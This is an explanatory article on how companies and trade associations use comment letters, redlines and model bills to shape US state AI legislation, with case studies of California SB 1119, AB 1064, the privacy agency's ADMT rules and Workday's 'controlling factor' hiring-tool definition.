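# How company comment letters and redlines shape the text of AI bills

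## What is a comment letter, and how does a company's wording get into a bill?

In a comment letter, a company, group or private citizen asks lawmakers or a government agency to adopt, reject or change a proposed law or rule. In US state legislatures it is often called a position letter, since it puts the writer on record for or against a bill. Companies that build or use artificial intelligence send these letters on AI bills, as do their trade associations. Some also send a redline, a copy of the bill marked with proposed deletions and insertions. A few write a model bill, a template for lawmakers to introduce as their own.

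Advocacy groups also write to lawmakers. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), with Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others, urged the US Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. California lawmakers consider more than 2,000 bills a year, and a single bill can draw dozens of letters, according to CalMatters (2026), a news outlet that covers the state's politics.

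Some letters support or oppose a bill outright, while others are conditional. "Support if amended" means that the writer will back the bill if its author makes the listed changes. "Oppose unless amended" means that the writer opposes the bill but will drop that opposition if the changes are made. The Computer & Communications Industry Association used the second label in a May 2026 letter about an Illinois chatbot bill (CCIA, 2026). Conditional letters matter most for a bill's wording, because the writer has to spell out what should change.

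### One bill, from draft to signature

California's SB 1119, a 2026 bill to protect children who use companion chatbots (AI programs that people talk to for company), shows where outside text can enter a bill.

A company's first chance to shape the wording comes before a bill exists. In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier chatbot bill, AB 1064. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026) describes how, in January 2026, the bill's sponsor, the child-safety group Common Sense Media, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, merged their rival proposals into one ballot measure, a law that voters would pass directly. Other advocates objected that the subject belonged in the legislature, and the partners halted the effort. SB 1119 then took up the abandoned measure's framework, according to the staff analysis in the Assembly Committee on Privacy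 and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The staff also recorded the bill as "author-sponsored". In California the author is the legislator who carries a bill and the sponsor is usually an outside group behind it, so the label did not show that a company had helped write the measure the bill drew on.

Outside drafting is common in California. The State Assembly's guide for citizens explains that anyone may persuade a member to take up an idea, and that the people who proposed it may then check that the draft contains what they wanted. Kroeger (2022), in *Groups as Lawmakers*, examined California bill analyses from 1993 to 2014 and found an outside sponsor on 40% of the bills that legislators introduced and on more than 60% of those that became law. These figures cover all kinds of outside people and organizations, not just companies. A company can also take the same model bill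 from state to state, as Workday, a maker of human-resources software, did with one on automated hiring tools. Sometimes lawmakers invite edits. In June 2026, two members of the US House published a draft bill to stop states from regulating AI model development, and they told Rozen (2026), in *US House lawmakers release draft bill to regulate AI*, that they wanted to hear from "stakeholders, experts, and the public" before introducing it.

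Once a member introduces a bill, it goes to a policy committee, which receives most of the position letters. Committee staff read them and write an analysis that summarizes the bill and lists its supporters and opponents, which members can use when they vote. For SB 1119's hearing on July 1, 2026, the staff reported that a coalition of trade associations under the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless its author eased the compliance duties. TechNet, a technology association, wrote separately about overlap with an existing chatbot law. Three groups that wanted a stricter bill, including Oakland Privacy, said they would support it if it was amended.

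Other committees are stricter about such letters. The Senate Elections & Constitutional Amendments Committee's *Policy on Support and Opposition Letters* excludes conditional positions from the bill analysis, and the Senate Human Services Committee has the same rule. The elections committee's staff also do not pass letters on to members. A company that wants one phrase changed therefore has good reason to skip the formal channel and send a redline directly to the staff of the bill's author. Steve Glazer, a former state senator, told CalMatters that "there's a lot of influencing that happens in the shadows", and that it usually differs from what groups put on the record.

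The letters on AB 1064, a 2025 bill, show the bargaining unusually clearly. On August 18, 2025, CCIA (2025) wrote to the Senate Appropriations Committee for itself and four other associations, complaining that the bill's definition of a companion chatbot could cover almost any chatbot. They asked at a minimum for an exclusion for bots "used solely for customer service purposes or task-specific interactions". Because that committee looks at cost, they added an estimate that the state could lose $2.7 billion to $40 billion a year in tax receipts. The estimate rests on the strong assumption that the bill would in effect ban most practical uses of AI in California. A month later the bill excluded customer-service bots and bots that companies use internally. Legislative staff wrote in the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) that Senate amendments had removed provisions and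 uses "that raised opposition concerns", which links the changes to the opponents as a group but not to any one letter.

Members can still amend the bill on the floor, where the whole chamber votes. It then goes through the other chamber in the same way. If the two chambers cannot agree on a text, three senators and three Assembly members form a conference committee to settle it. According to the Assembly's guide, these meetings are arranged quickly at the end of a session and are easy to miss. This favors groups that have people at the Capitol. SB 1119 passed the Senate 39 to 0, and the Assembly passed its amended version on August 31, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026), a bill-tracking page.

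A bill goes to the governor last. OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom in support of SB 1119 on August 28, three days before the Assembly vote. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also approached the governor directly. It was unclear whether this changed the text, and a person familiar with the matter denied that the two men had spoken in the week before passage. On September 10 Newsom signed 13 child-safety bills, and MLex's *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) listed limits on teenagers' use of chatbots among the results.

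A California governor can sign or veto a policy bill but cannot reword it, so a letter at this stage can only help get that bill signed or vetoed, though it may affect the wording of a new bill the next year. On AB 1064, CCIA (2025) and the same four associations thanked the bill's author for the amendments but asked Newsom for a veto. He vetoed the bill and promised to work on a new one the next year.

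New York leaves a bill's text open for longer because the governor can sign it on the condition that legislators change it. They then pass the agreed change as a second bill, called a chapter amendment. The governor's proposed edits reach lawmakers as a redline, as Dayen explains in *The American Prospect*, and they can be sweeping, as they were for the RAISE Act, a 2025 bill on advanced AI models. *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023), by the open-government group Reinvent Albany, describes the procedure step by step. The governor, the leaders of both chambers and the bill's sponsors negotiate in private, and lobbyists, community groups and state agencies can all press for changes. The result is a handshake agreement, and the original text applies until the second bill becomes law, usually between January and March. In one 2022 case, legislators passed a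 bill letting the state comptroller review certain contracts worth more than $85,000 before the state signed them, and the governor agreed to sign the bill only if the threshold rose to $125,000.

Chapter amendments are common. Reinvent Albany's *One in Nine Bills Introduced by NYS Legislature Becomes Law* (2025) counted 197 signed bills, out of 1,453, whose approval messages pointed to a possible chapter amendment, or about one in seven. These amendments are negotiated after the session ends, and the outcome depends on who takes part. In *Understanding Chapter Amendments*, Carlucci, a former state senator who now advises organizations on dealing with government, tells businesses to stay engaged during that period. He says the core goal of a bill survives the process, but Reinvent Albany warns that governors sometimes weaken a bill beyond recognition.

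### Definitions, thresholds and exemptions

Companies ask for many changes to AI bills, including lower penalties, later deadlines and no right for private citizens to sue. Definitions, thresholds and exemptions attract the most attention because they determine whether a company has any duties under the law. A definition sets which products or firms the law covers. A threshold is a number, such as training cost, computing power or revenue, above which the law applies. An exemption excludes something the definition would otherwise include.

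Here is an invented clause that contains all three:

> This Act applies to any company with yearly revenue above $500 million that offers a chatbot able to act as a companion, except a chatbot that solely handles customer service.

Changing "able" to "sold" would limit the law to products that companies market as companions. It would no longer cover a general assistant such as ChatGPT, which can act as a friend to a lonely user but is sold as a tool for work and study. Changing "revenue" to "profit" would exempt any AI developer that loses money, however big it is. Without "solely", the maker of a companion app could argue that the whole app is exempt because it also answers billing questions. None of these edits changes a safety duty, so a reader who skimmed the bill only for its duties would miss them.

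AB 1064's first definition covered human-like chatbots that would foreseeably meet a user's "social needs", show human traits and keep up a relationship over several conversations. The later version covered only chatbots that simulated a lasting human-like relationship, remembered earlier conversations, asked unprompted emotional questions and kept up a dialogue on personal matters. A product had to meet every condition, so each added condition excluded some products. The associations still called the new version too broad. They gave the example of a bot that prompts a child to write about their feelings in a journal, which would count as asking an unprompted emotional question. That objection has some force, but one would also expect it from groups whose members sell chatbots. The bill's text alone doesn't show whether legislators were moved by the argument or by the industry's interests.

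As of July 2026, SB 1119 exempted universities that offer a chatbot only for teaching and employers that offer one only to staff, but it had no size threshold. American Innovators Network, an industry group, complained that the bill would cost startups disproportionately. A size threshold usually addresses that kind of complaint.

### What lawmakers and agencies owe a commenter

Legislators don't have to read a comment letter, answer it or explain why they ignored it, and a letter that arrives after a bill has passed or died has no effect, according to the California State Assembly's guide. California's letters are public records, but staff release them only on request, bill by bill. When CalMatters (2026) asked for the letters the Assembly had received up to February 10, 2026, they came in May, after many of the bills had advanced, changed heavily or died. Two bills to put the letters online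 stalled that spring. At least ten other state legislatures post advocacy letters online, according to Common Cause, a good-government group.

Federal agencies, which write the detailed rules that carry out the statutes Congress passes, face stricter requirements. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency generally has to publish a proposed rule, invite written comments from anyone, and consider those comments before issuing the final version. The comments go into a docket, the public file for that proposal, which most agencies post on a government website. Agencies also publish requests for information (RFIs), which invite comments before anyone has drafted a rule or plan. The duty to consider comments applies to proposed rules, so an RFI commits an agency to much less.

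Agencies must consider comments but don't have to agree with them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Love on 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record they can defend in court. A legislature, by contrast, may change a bill in response to a company's comments without replying to the company.

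The European Commission, which proposes European Union laws, collects comments from companies, groups and citizens through a website called "Have your say". It invites comments while it prepares a proposal and again after it publishes one, and posts the responses online. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then amend the proposal, and much of the lobbying over wording happens at that stage, outside the website.

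### Why companies write both alone and together

A trade association is a group that companies pay to represent their shared interests. CCIA and TechNet do this in Washington and the US states, and DigitalEurope does it in Brussels for technology companies and national industry associations. CCIA says its members together employ more than 1.6 million people.

Companies use associations partly to save money. Dozens of legislatures take up AI bills, and an association can cover many of them with a small staff by reusing text. The opening of the letter that CCIA (2026) sent to a Maryland committee in March 2026 closely matches that of its Illinois letter of May. The August 2025 letter on AB 1064 went to the Appropriations Committee but ended with an appeal to "Senate Judiciary members", most likely left over from an earlier draft. An association also spares its members some bad publicity, because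 readers see its name on a request to weaken a child-safety bill and not the name of the company that wanted the change.

An association, however, can ask only for what its members agree on, which is often vague. Gilrein (2025), writing to Rhode Island's legislature for TechNet about an AI bill, asked lawmakers to first check whether existing laws already covered the risks. A company with a more specific aim, or one its rivals don't share, has to write its own letter. It also gets the credit if the letter is popular. OpenAI's letter on SB 1119 praised the bill's authors by name and pointed to the company's own work on youth safety. Eight weeks earlier, the Chamber of Commerce coalition had opposed the bill unless it was amended. The bill changed in between, so OpenAI and the rest of the industry may have disagreed less than the two positions suggest.

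## How can a change in a bill be traced to a company's letter?

To trace a change, a researcher needs the company's request, the edit to the bill and some reason to think that the request led to the edit. The edit is usually easy to find. California, for example, posts each version of a bill and marks what changed from the previous one. Requests are harder to find because they are spread across several kinds of records, each incomplete in its own way.

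### What the public records leave out

Most people start with the committee analysis because it is public and short, but committee staff decide how much of each argument to include. They may reduce a letter that proposes new wording for five definitions to one sentence about compliance costs. Jerry Hill, a former state senator, complained to CalMatters that some staff slanted their analyses, and said lawmakers would be better informed if everyone could read the letters. CalMatters asked the Legislature for the letters as they came in, for its public database of state politics, Digital Democracy. The Legislature refused, so CalMatters has to infer each group's position from the analyses and from brief testimony at hearings.

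Some associations post their own letters. CCIA's website carries *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025), a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies opposing a bill on automated decisions. The heading gives the hearing date and the version of the bill the letter addresses, as amended on April 10. Readers need that version to make sense of the letter's requests. However, groups choose which letters to post, and the letters on file may have little to do with the outcome. Of 79 letters to New York legislators about the RAISE Act, 73 supported it, according to the San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet. The governor then negotiated a weaker text in private.

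Lobbying disclosures list bills and sums of money but seldom the wording a client wants. Federal lobbyists report every quarter, and the U.S. House of Representatives instructs them to "BE SPECIFIC" and name the sections of a bill that interest them as well as its number. The House's model entry gives the number and title of a defense spending bill and then "Title 2, all provisions relating to environmental restoration". Such an entry shows which part of the bill the client cared about, but not whether the client wanted it strengthened, weakened or removed.

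California's rules are similar. Under the Fair Political Practices Commission's *Lobbying Manual* (2019), companies that employ lobbyists report which bills they tried to influence and how much they paid. Lobbying coalitions also report how much their members contributed, which helps when a company lobbies under a joint name. The San Francisco Public Press found in the state's lobbying records that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, spent $200,000 lobbying on SB 53, California's 2025 law on the safety of advanced AI models. The figure doesn't show which words the company wanted changed.

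Freedom-of-information laws let anyone request documents that officials hold, and are often the only way to get an email or a redline. The federal law does not cover Congress, so a request can get an agency's emails but not a senator's. Agencies also publish more without being asked. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) posted in full the comment letters on its draft rules, including a January 2025 letter in which business associations urged it to withdraw the rules.

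Germany comes closest to routinely publishing lobbyists' requests. Since March 2024, lobbyists there have had to use a public register to list the legislative projects they are trying to influence and to upload their main position papers. Phone calls and informal edits still leave no text behind. The European Union's Transparency Register gives an organization's approximate yearly lobbying spending and the EU proposals it follows, but organizations don't have to upload what they sent. The European Commission also lists meetings between its senior officials and lobbyists, but an outsider usually has to file a request under the EU's access-to-documents rules to see a paper that a company handed over at one of them.

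### Why the correspondence on SB 53 stayed closed

Legislators cut back several of SB 53's requirements in the last weeks before it passed in September 2025. The San Francisco Public Press asked for documents on contacts with industry that took place while the bill was being developed. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's main author, did not respond, and officials in the Legislature declined to release any documents.

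They could do so because California's general Public Records Act does not apply to the Legislature, as *Legislative bodies* explains in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' guide to state open-records laws. When someone requested legislators' emails under that act in 2024, the California State Assembly treated the request as one under a separate law, the Legislative Open Records Act (*Legislative Open Records Act Request*, 2024).

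That law opens by declaring that access to information about the Legislature's work is a "fundamental and necessary right of every citizen". It then lets the Legislature withhold eleven kinds of record, according to Justia's *2007 California Government Code Article 3.5. Legislative Open Records Act* (2007). One is "Correspondence of and to individual Members of the Legislature and their staff". FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code* (2025) shows the same wording in January 2025. The exemptions also cover preliminary drafts, and a redline could well count as one.

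An exception in the same law makes public the official file that each committee keeps on a bill. The file includes written comments sent to the committee, except those that the committee or its staff decide are confidential and those that the staff of a committee that reviews costs did not use in their analysis. The public can therefore usually read a redline that a company attaches to a letter to the committee, but usually can't read the same redline if the company emails it to an aide of the bill's author.

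The California State Assembly's *Procedure for Examining Assembly Legislative Records* seems to allow slightly more access. It exempts letters to members "on matters other than legislation", which suggests that a company's letter to a member about a bill should be open. But its list of exemptions is not exhaustive and the statute's exemptions are broader, so a requester can't count on getting the letter.

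Officials who refuse a records request have four working days to justify the refusal in writing, or ten when the Legislature is out of session, but they do not have to give much detail. *California Courts and the Legislative Open Records Act* (Micheli, 2024) describes a 2008 appeal in which the court accepted the Legislature's brief statement that any other documents it held were exempt, with examples of the exemptions. A requester can sue, and the judge may then read the documents in private, but the requester has to argue the case without knowing what they are.

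None of this shows that companies wrote the late changes to SB 53. The closed files may hold a redline from an industry lobbyist or nothing of interest. Because of refusals like this one, a missing document is very weak evidence that no request was made.

### Eighteen signatures and one drafter

Even a published letter can mislead readers about who wrote it. In early 2025, the California Privacy Protection Agency was working on rules for automated decision-making technology (ADMT), software that makes or helps make decisions about people. On February 19, 18 members of the California Legislature sent the agency a two-page letter on the Legislature's letterhead, *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (2025). They argued that the agency had no authority to regulate AI, cited costs of $3.5 billion in the first year and 98,000 initial job losses, and urged the agency to "redraft all of your regulations".

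The California Chamber of Commerce had drafted the letter. Jacqui Irwin, the Assembly member who signed it first, confirmed this to reporters about three weeks later, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency's AI Rule* (2025). The Chamber declined to say whether it had played a role.

A careful reader who compared the Chamber's own comments with the legislators' letter would only have suspected that the Chamber had a hand in the letter. The Chamber filed its comments on February 18, one day before the legislators' letter. In them, according to the summary in CalChamber (2025), it argued that the agency was exceeding its statutory authority and encroaching on the work of the Legislature and the governor. The legislators' letter makes the same argument, but legislators might well make it unprompted, since it defends their own powers. The Chamber also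 publicized the $3.5 billion estimate, but that figure came from the agency's own economic assessment, so any critic could have used it. The wording would not have revealed much either, because the Chamber's staff contact on the rules had once been chief consultant to the Assembly's privacy committee and knew the Capitol's writing style.

The signers may have agreed with every word, and legislators are free to adopt text they like, but the agency heard from one interest twice and had no way to know it. Even after Irwin's confirmation, other groups still treated the letter as the legislators' own. An open letter published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) answered it that way in April. In June, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Public Comment on CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations* (2025) quoted it as the view of state legislators. The U.S. Chamber,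 which is separate from the California Chamber, asked the agency to do nothing more on automated decisions until it had aligned itself with that letter and one from the governor.

On April 4, about six weeks after the letter arrived, the agency's board narrowed key definitions and dropped limits on using personal data for targeted advertising and AI training. The timing doesn't show that the letter caused these changes, because the board had other reasons to weaken the rules. Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Agency Cuts Back AI Rules Amid Tech Pressure* (2025) quotes one member, Alastair Mactaggart, as saying that "we will be sued repeatedly and by many parties" if the rules passed. Business groups were also lobbying the agency under their own names.

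Governor Newsom also wrote to the board, urging it to regulate lightly, according to KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He’s on Big Tech’s Side*. His letter is dated April 23, so it cannot explain the April 4 cuts, but it may have influenced a unanimous vote to weaken the rules soon afterwards. Jefferson Public Radio's *California regulator weakens AI rules, giving Big Tech more leeway to track you* (2025) attributed that vote to combined pressure from business groups, lawmakers and the governor.

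### Comparing texts by computer

Requests that consist of long stretches of ready-made text leave better evidence. When a company circulates a model bill, a computer can search thousands of bills for its sentences. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025), a team from Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), did this for AI legislation in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*. They collected 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, 240 from Congress and 1,564 from the states and Washington, D.C.

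One paper split each bill into sentences, dropped those shorter than ten words, and compared the rest with the sentences of three model bills. Two sentences matched if they scored at least 80 out of 100 on a similarity measure. A bill counted as "highly similar" to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences had a match in it. Legal drafting is full of stock phrases, so one match could easily be a coincidence, but ten are much less likely to be.

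The similarity score depends on how many single characters one would have to delete or insert to turn one text into the other:

> score = 100 × (1 − edits ÷ combined length of the two texts)

Here are two versions of an invented clause, using the change from "able" to "sold" discussed earlier:

> a chatbot able to act as a friend to a child
>
> a chatbot sold to act as a friend to a child

Each version has 44 characters, counting spaces, for a combined length of 88. "Able" and "sold" share the letter l, so the change takes three deletions (a, b, e) and three insertions (s, o, d), or six edits. The score is 100 × (1 − 6 ÷ 88), which is 93.2. Because this is above 80, the test counts the two as the same sentence, even though the second version covers far fewer products. The score would fall below 80 only after 18 edits, equivalent to replacing nine letters.

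Pham and colleagues used a variant called the partial ratio. Their software, RapidFuzz, finds the stretch of the longer text that best fits the shorter one and scores only that stretch. In one of its examples, "this is a test" and "this is a test!" score 96.6 on the ordinary measure and 100 on the partial one. The partial score would also be 100 if a legislator copied the chatbot clause and added "if the child pays for it", even though the addition would remove most of the clause's effect. The measure can also miss a paraphrase. "Software that a minor could come to treat as a friend" means nearly the same as the first clause but would score well below 80.

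With these settings, Pham and colleagues found the following numbers of highly similar bills:

| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to mid-April) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, a civil-rights group | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a network of conservative state legislators and businesses | 0 | 2 | 2 |

That makes 25 matches among 1,804 bills, so wholesale copying of these three models was rare. The civil-rights group's text appeared more often than Workday's, and several of its matches were bills in Congress, where Workday had none. The ACLU is not neutral, since it endorsed a Senate bill that follows the Lawyers' Committee model almost sentence by sentence, and one of its lawyers has criticized Workday's model in the press. But the team used the same counting rule for all three models, so the ACLU's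 position matters more for how the team interpreted the numbers. They suggested that press coverage and advocacy against Workday's bill may partly explain the bill's decline in 2025. That is possible, but one match in an incomplete year is weak evidence for any explanation.

Pham and colleagues' results largely match earlier reporting. In early 2024 The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* compared a leaked copy of Workday's model bill with state bills and named six with closely similar language, in California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington. Pham and colleagues' test missed Connecticut's SB 2 and added an Oklahoma bill, HB 3835.

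The Connecticut miss is the most instructive result because Connecticut is one of the states where a legislator admitted the contact. Senator James Maroney told The Record that he had considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him the model bill. He was still revising SB 2 at the time, and Pham and colleagues compared only the latest version of each bill, so later edits may have pushed the bill below the cutoff. They also trimmed bills longer than 5,000 words to the passages around AI keywords, which could have removed matching sentences. In Illinois and Rhode Island, the wording matched, but Workday said it had not lobbied on AI governance in either state. Legislators there could have copied the wording from another state's bill.

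A match shows that two texts are related, but not which came first. The Lawyers' Committee released its model in December 2023 and Workday's text became public in March 2024, yet both have matches from 2023. Pham and colleagues say they cannot explain the early Workday matches. Workday may have shared its draft privately with legislators, or it may have borrowed from existing bills. ALEC finished its model in August 2024, when most state legislatures had adjourned for the year, so its two matches from 2024 may also have come before the model.

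The method also works poorly for ordinary comment letters. The trade associations that wrote about AB 1064 wanted an exclusion for bots "used solely for customer service purposes", a phrase too short for a test that needs ten whole sentences. To trace requests like that, someone has to read the letter alongside each version of the bill.

### A ladder of proof

Claims that a company shaped a bill can rest on very different amounts of evidence. It helps to ask how far up this ladder a claim gets:

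1. **The company made the request.** A dated letter, redline or model bill asks for the change.
2. **The wording matches.** The new text uses the company's language, or does exactly what the company asked. An odd phrase or a copied mistake is better evidence than a standard legal term.
3. **The change came after the request.** The earlier version of the bill lacked it.
4. **Other explanations are weak.** No other group asked for the same thing, no older law contains the wording, and the lawmakers had no obvious reason to make the change anyway.
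5. **A drafter confirms it.** Someone who helped write the text says where the wording came from.

The evidence tying the customer-service exclusion in AB 1064 to a company's letter is strong on the request and the timing, and fairly strong on the wording, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. Legislative staff credited the bill's opponents as a group, and a legislator could easily have thought of exempting customer-service bots without help. The same problem applies to the privacy agency's retreat, since the board faced threats of lawsuits and open lobbying by other business groups.

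Even a drafter's own account may not show whether a company's letter changed a bill. Maroney said he had considered Workday's ideas, but not that the wording of his Connecticut bill came from Workday. Irwin confirmed who wrote the letter to the privacy agency, but that doesn't show whether the letter worked. Andrew Gounardes, the state senator who sponsored the RAISE Act, told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office had insisted on California's approach, which leaves open who had persuaded the governor.

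Motives also affect how far an account of a bill's origins can be trusted, since lobbyists like to claim credit and legislators like to look independent. When Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill on automated decision tools in 2024, her press release quoted a Workday lobbyist who was "pleased to have contributed to its development". Both sides wanted to advertise the partnership, so the quote is good evidence that they were in contact but weak evidence of how much Workday contributed. Irwin's admission is more credible because it embarrassed the signers, including her.

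### What preference attainment measures

The ladder deals with one change at a time. To compare many groups across many bills, political scientists often use preference attainment, the share of a group's stated requests that the final text satisfies. If a company asks for ten changes and the law includes six of them, its preference attainment is 60%. If a consumer group's is 30%, the company ended up closer to what it wanted than the consumer group did. The measure also works when the lobbying happened in private, as long as the request appears somewhere in public.

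The percentage of a company's requests that end up in a bill can't show that the company caused the changes. Lawmakers may have wanted them already, or a more powerful group may have asked for them too. The percentage also depends on how groups choose their requests. A company can lower its percentage by adding demands it expects to lose, or raise it by asking only for changes it knows are coming. And unless the researcher weights the requests, a delayed deadline counts as much as an exemption for the company's main product.

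The worst distortion comes from early influence. A company whose model bill became the first draft has little left to ask for, so it may make no requests for a researcher to score, even though its biggest success came before the counting began.

Scoring whether a request was met also takes judgment. The Chamber-drafted letter urged the privacy agency to redraft all its rules. The agency narrowed the rules and approved them in July 2025, and CalChamber said it was disappointed. One researcher could record that request as partly met and another as refused. On AB 1064, the trade associations got their exclusion for customer-service bots, still called the definition too broad, and then got the veto they asked for. They got part of what they wanted in the bill's final text, but all of it once the bill was vetoed, at least until the next year's bill.

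## Why did bills in several states share one definition of a hiring tool?

Early in 2024, AI bills in six states defined the software they would regulate in almost the same words, which closely matched Workday's confidential model bill. Laufer (2024), in *Workday's Perspective on AI Regulation at the State-Level*, told legislators on the company's behalf that its platform processes nearly one in four US job applications. The definition would therefore determine whether Workday and the thousands of employers who are its customers had any new duties.

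### How the wording spread

Workday began lobbying state lawmakers before most of the bills existed. In October 2023, Chandler Morse, a vice president, told Maryland lawmakers that the company was in active discussions in at least five state capitals, according to The Record. That December, another Workday lobbyist, Jarrell Cook, testified in Washington State alongside executives from Microsoft and Salesforce, and said that "most lawmakers are not running for office thinking about AI" as often as Workday does. On March 1, 2024, a Workday executive presented the company's proposals to a working group of legislators from several states, convened by Connecticut senator James Maroney.

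Workday's main argument was uniformity. Morse said states should settle on a common model so that regulation would not "collapse under its own weight". Some legislators already wanted the same thing. Representative Clyde Shavers, who sponsored Washington's bill, said he had worked on it with Workday and other technology companies, and had also spoken to a California legislator whose bill Workday supported. He wanted to spare companies conflicting state rules. Maroney had earlier used the same working group to help spread Connecticut's data-privacy law to other states. So legislators were getting text from each other as well as from Workday. Lobbying alone was not enough, since nobody in Maryland had introduced a bill when The Record published its story.

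Copying among legislators would also explain the matches in Illinois and Rhode Island, where Workday denied lobbying. The text of the Illinois bill gives that denial some support, because its drafters probably worked from AB 331, a 2023 California bill by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, rather than from her 2024 bill, AB 2930, which Workday endorsed. LegiScan's *IL HB5116* (2024) summarizes a rule that would have made anyone using a covered tool send an impact assessment, a written review of the tool's purpose, data and risks, to the state's Department of Human Rights within 60 days of completing it. AB 331 had the same 60-day rule for sending assessments to California's Civil Rights Department, but AB 2930 dropped it, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) explains.

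It is still unclear where AB 331's wording came from, or who first used the model's key phrase, "controlling factor". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 331 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2023) shows that the phrase was in the bill by April 2023, almost a year before Workday's draft became public.

### What "controlling factor" leaves out

Most of the bills covered consequential decisions, meaning those with serious effects on a person, such as hiring, lending or housing. New York's covered only hiring, promotion and firing. The bills chiefly required companies that develop or use decision software to carry out a yearly impact assessment. Most also required notice to the people affected.

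These duties apply only if the software counts as an "automated decision tool". The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 1951* (2024) has the usual definition. The software must use AI, and someone must have "specifically developed and marketed" it, or specifically modified it, to make consequential decisions or be "a controlling factor" in making them. The bill does not define "controlling". The New York State Senate's *S. 5641--A* (2023), whose wording matches the line that The Record quoted from Workday's template, defines a controlling factor as one "weighted more than all other factors combined".

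Suppose an employer gets 1,000 applications. Its software scores them and marks 900 for rejection. A manager formally approves all 900 rejections in three hours, or 12 seconds each, so in practice the software rejected these people.

Under Washington's wording, the first issue is what the vendor built and sold the software to do. If the vendor's brochure describes it as an aid to recruiters, the employer can argue that the bill does not apply, however the manager used it. Under New York's wording, an employer could avoid the bill by adopting a policy that gives the software's score and the manager's judgment equal weight. The score would then not outweigh everything else, even if the manager's judgment never changed a result.

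An exempt employer would not have to assess the software for bias or tell applicants about it. Applicants could still sue under ordinary discrimination law, but they would first have to suspect that software was involved.

### The critics' case and Workday's reply

Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, made the most detailed case against the clause in *Washingtonians Deserve Better Than HB 1951* (January 2024). He pointed out that an employment decision is already unlawful if race, sex or disability was a motivating factor, even when other factors played a part. A "controlling factor" test would therefore treat software more leniently than existing law treats human decision-makers. He also said that people often defer to software recommendations, but he offered to supply the research rather than citing it.

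The next month Scherer (2024), in *Testimony of the Center for Democracy & Technology on Senate Bill 2*, told Connecticut's lawmakers that once a company decides its tool is not a controlling factor, it need not disclose the tool, so no outsider can dispute the decision. He pointed to New York City's law on AI in hiring, which also covers only tools with a dominant effect. Researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and Data & Society had found that few companies were publishing the audits and notices the law requires. That evidence is relevant, but it doesn't show whether the cause was a weak definition or weak enforcement, and Consumer Reports was itself campaigning against the clause.

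This objection applied less to Connecticut's bill than to Washington's. Connecticut's bill had the usual definition and a second one, for "high-risk" systems, that depended on the part a system played "when deployed". Under the second definition, a record of 900 approvals out of 900 could have counted against an employer if a regulator saw it.

The critics' second complaint was that companies would assess themselves. Scherer said vendors had already published misleading assessments, some by choosing favorable data and others by giving an outside reviewer only part of the data. He wanted independent auditors with full access. Under the New York bill, a company that complied with the state's rules would have counted as complying with any local audit law, so its own assessment could have replaced the audit that New York City requires.

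The third complaint was that people harmed by a tool could not sue. Cody Venzke, a lawyer at the ACLU, told The Record that most people would expect to be able to sue. The complaint was true of AB 2930, which left enforcement to public officials, but not of every bill with the clause. Washington's bill would have let people sue over discriminatory tools under the state's existing civil-rights law. The ACLU's Rhode Island branch supported that state's bill, partly because it would allow "recourse for any discriminatory use", though its *Testimony on 24-H 7521* (2024) disclaims any expertise in the tools.

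Workday replied that a decision in which AI is the controlling factor differs from one in which "an informed human is in the loop", stays in control and is accountable for the result. It called impact assessments a "tried and tested tool" and noted that in California the attorney general and the Civil Rights Department would oversee compliance. In a related argument for self-assessment, California's committee staff said that developers and users know the most about their systems.

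Workday's distinction is real, since a recruiter who reads every application and glances at a score is doing something different from the manager who spends 12 seconds on each rejection. But the clause exempts both because it doesn't test whether the human was informed. Legislators could have included such a test. California's SB 7, as introduced in 2025, would have required a human reviewer to "conduct its own investigation" before a decision, according to the National Law Review. The manager would fail that test, and the careful recruiter would probably pass.

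### How AB 2930 lost Workday's support

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 2930 in February 2024 with the clause in it. Workday and Microsoft endorsed the bill, but most of the industry did not. A coalition of trade associations opposed it, arguing, among other things, that "controlling factor" needed to be clearer or narrower.

On April 3, fifteen consumer, labor and civil-rights groups sent her a "support if amended" letter with a redline. In the letter, Consumer Reports' *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), the groups asked her to replace "controlling factor" with "contributing factor" and to delete the test based on what a vendor had built and marketed its tool to do. They also wanted independent auditors and the return of the right to sue, which AB 331 had included.

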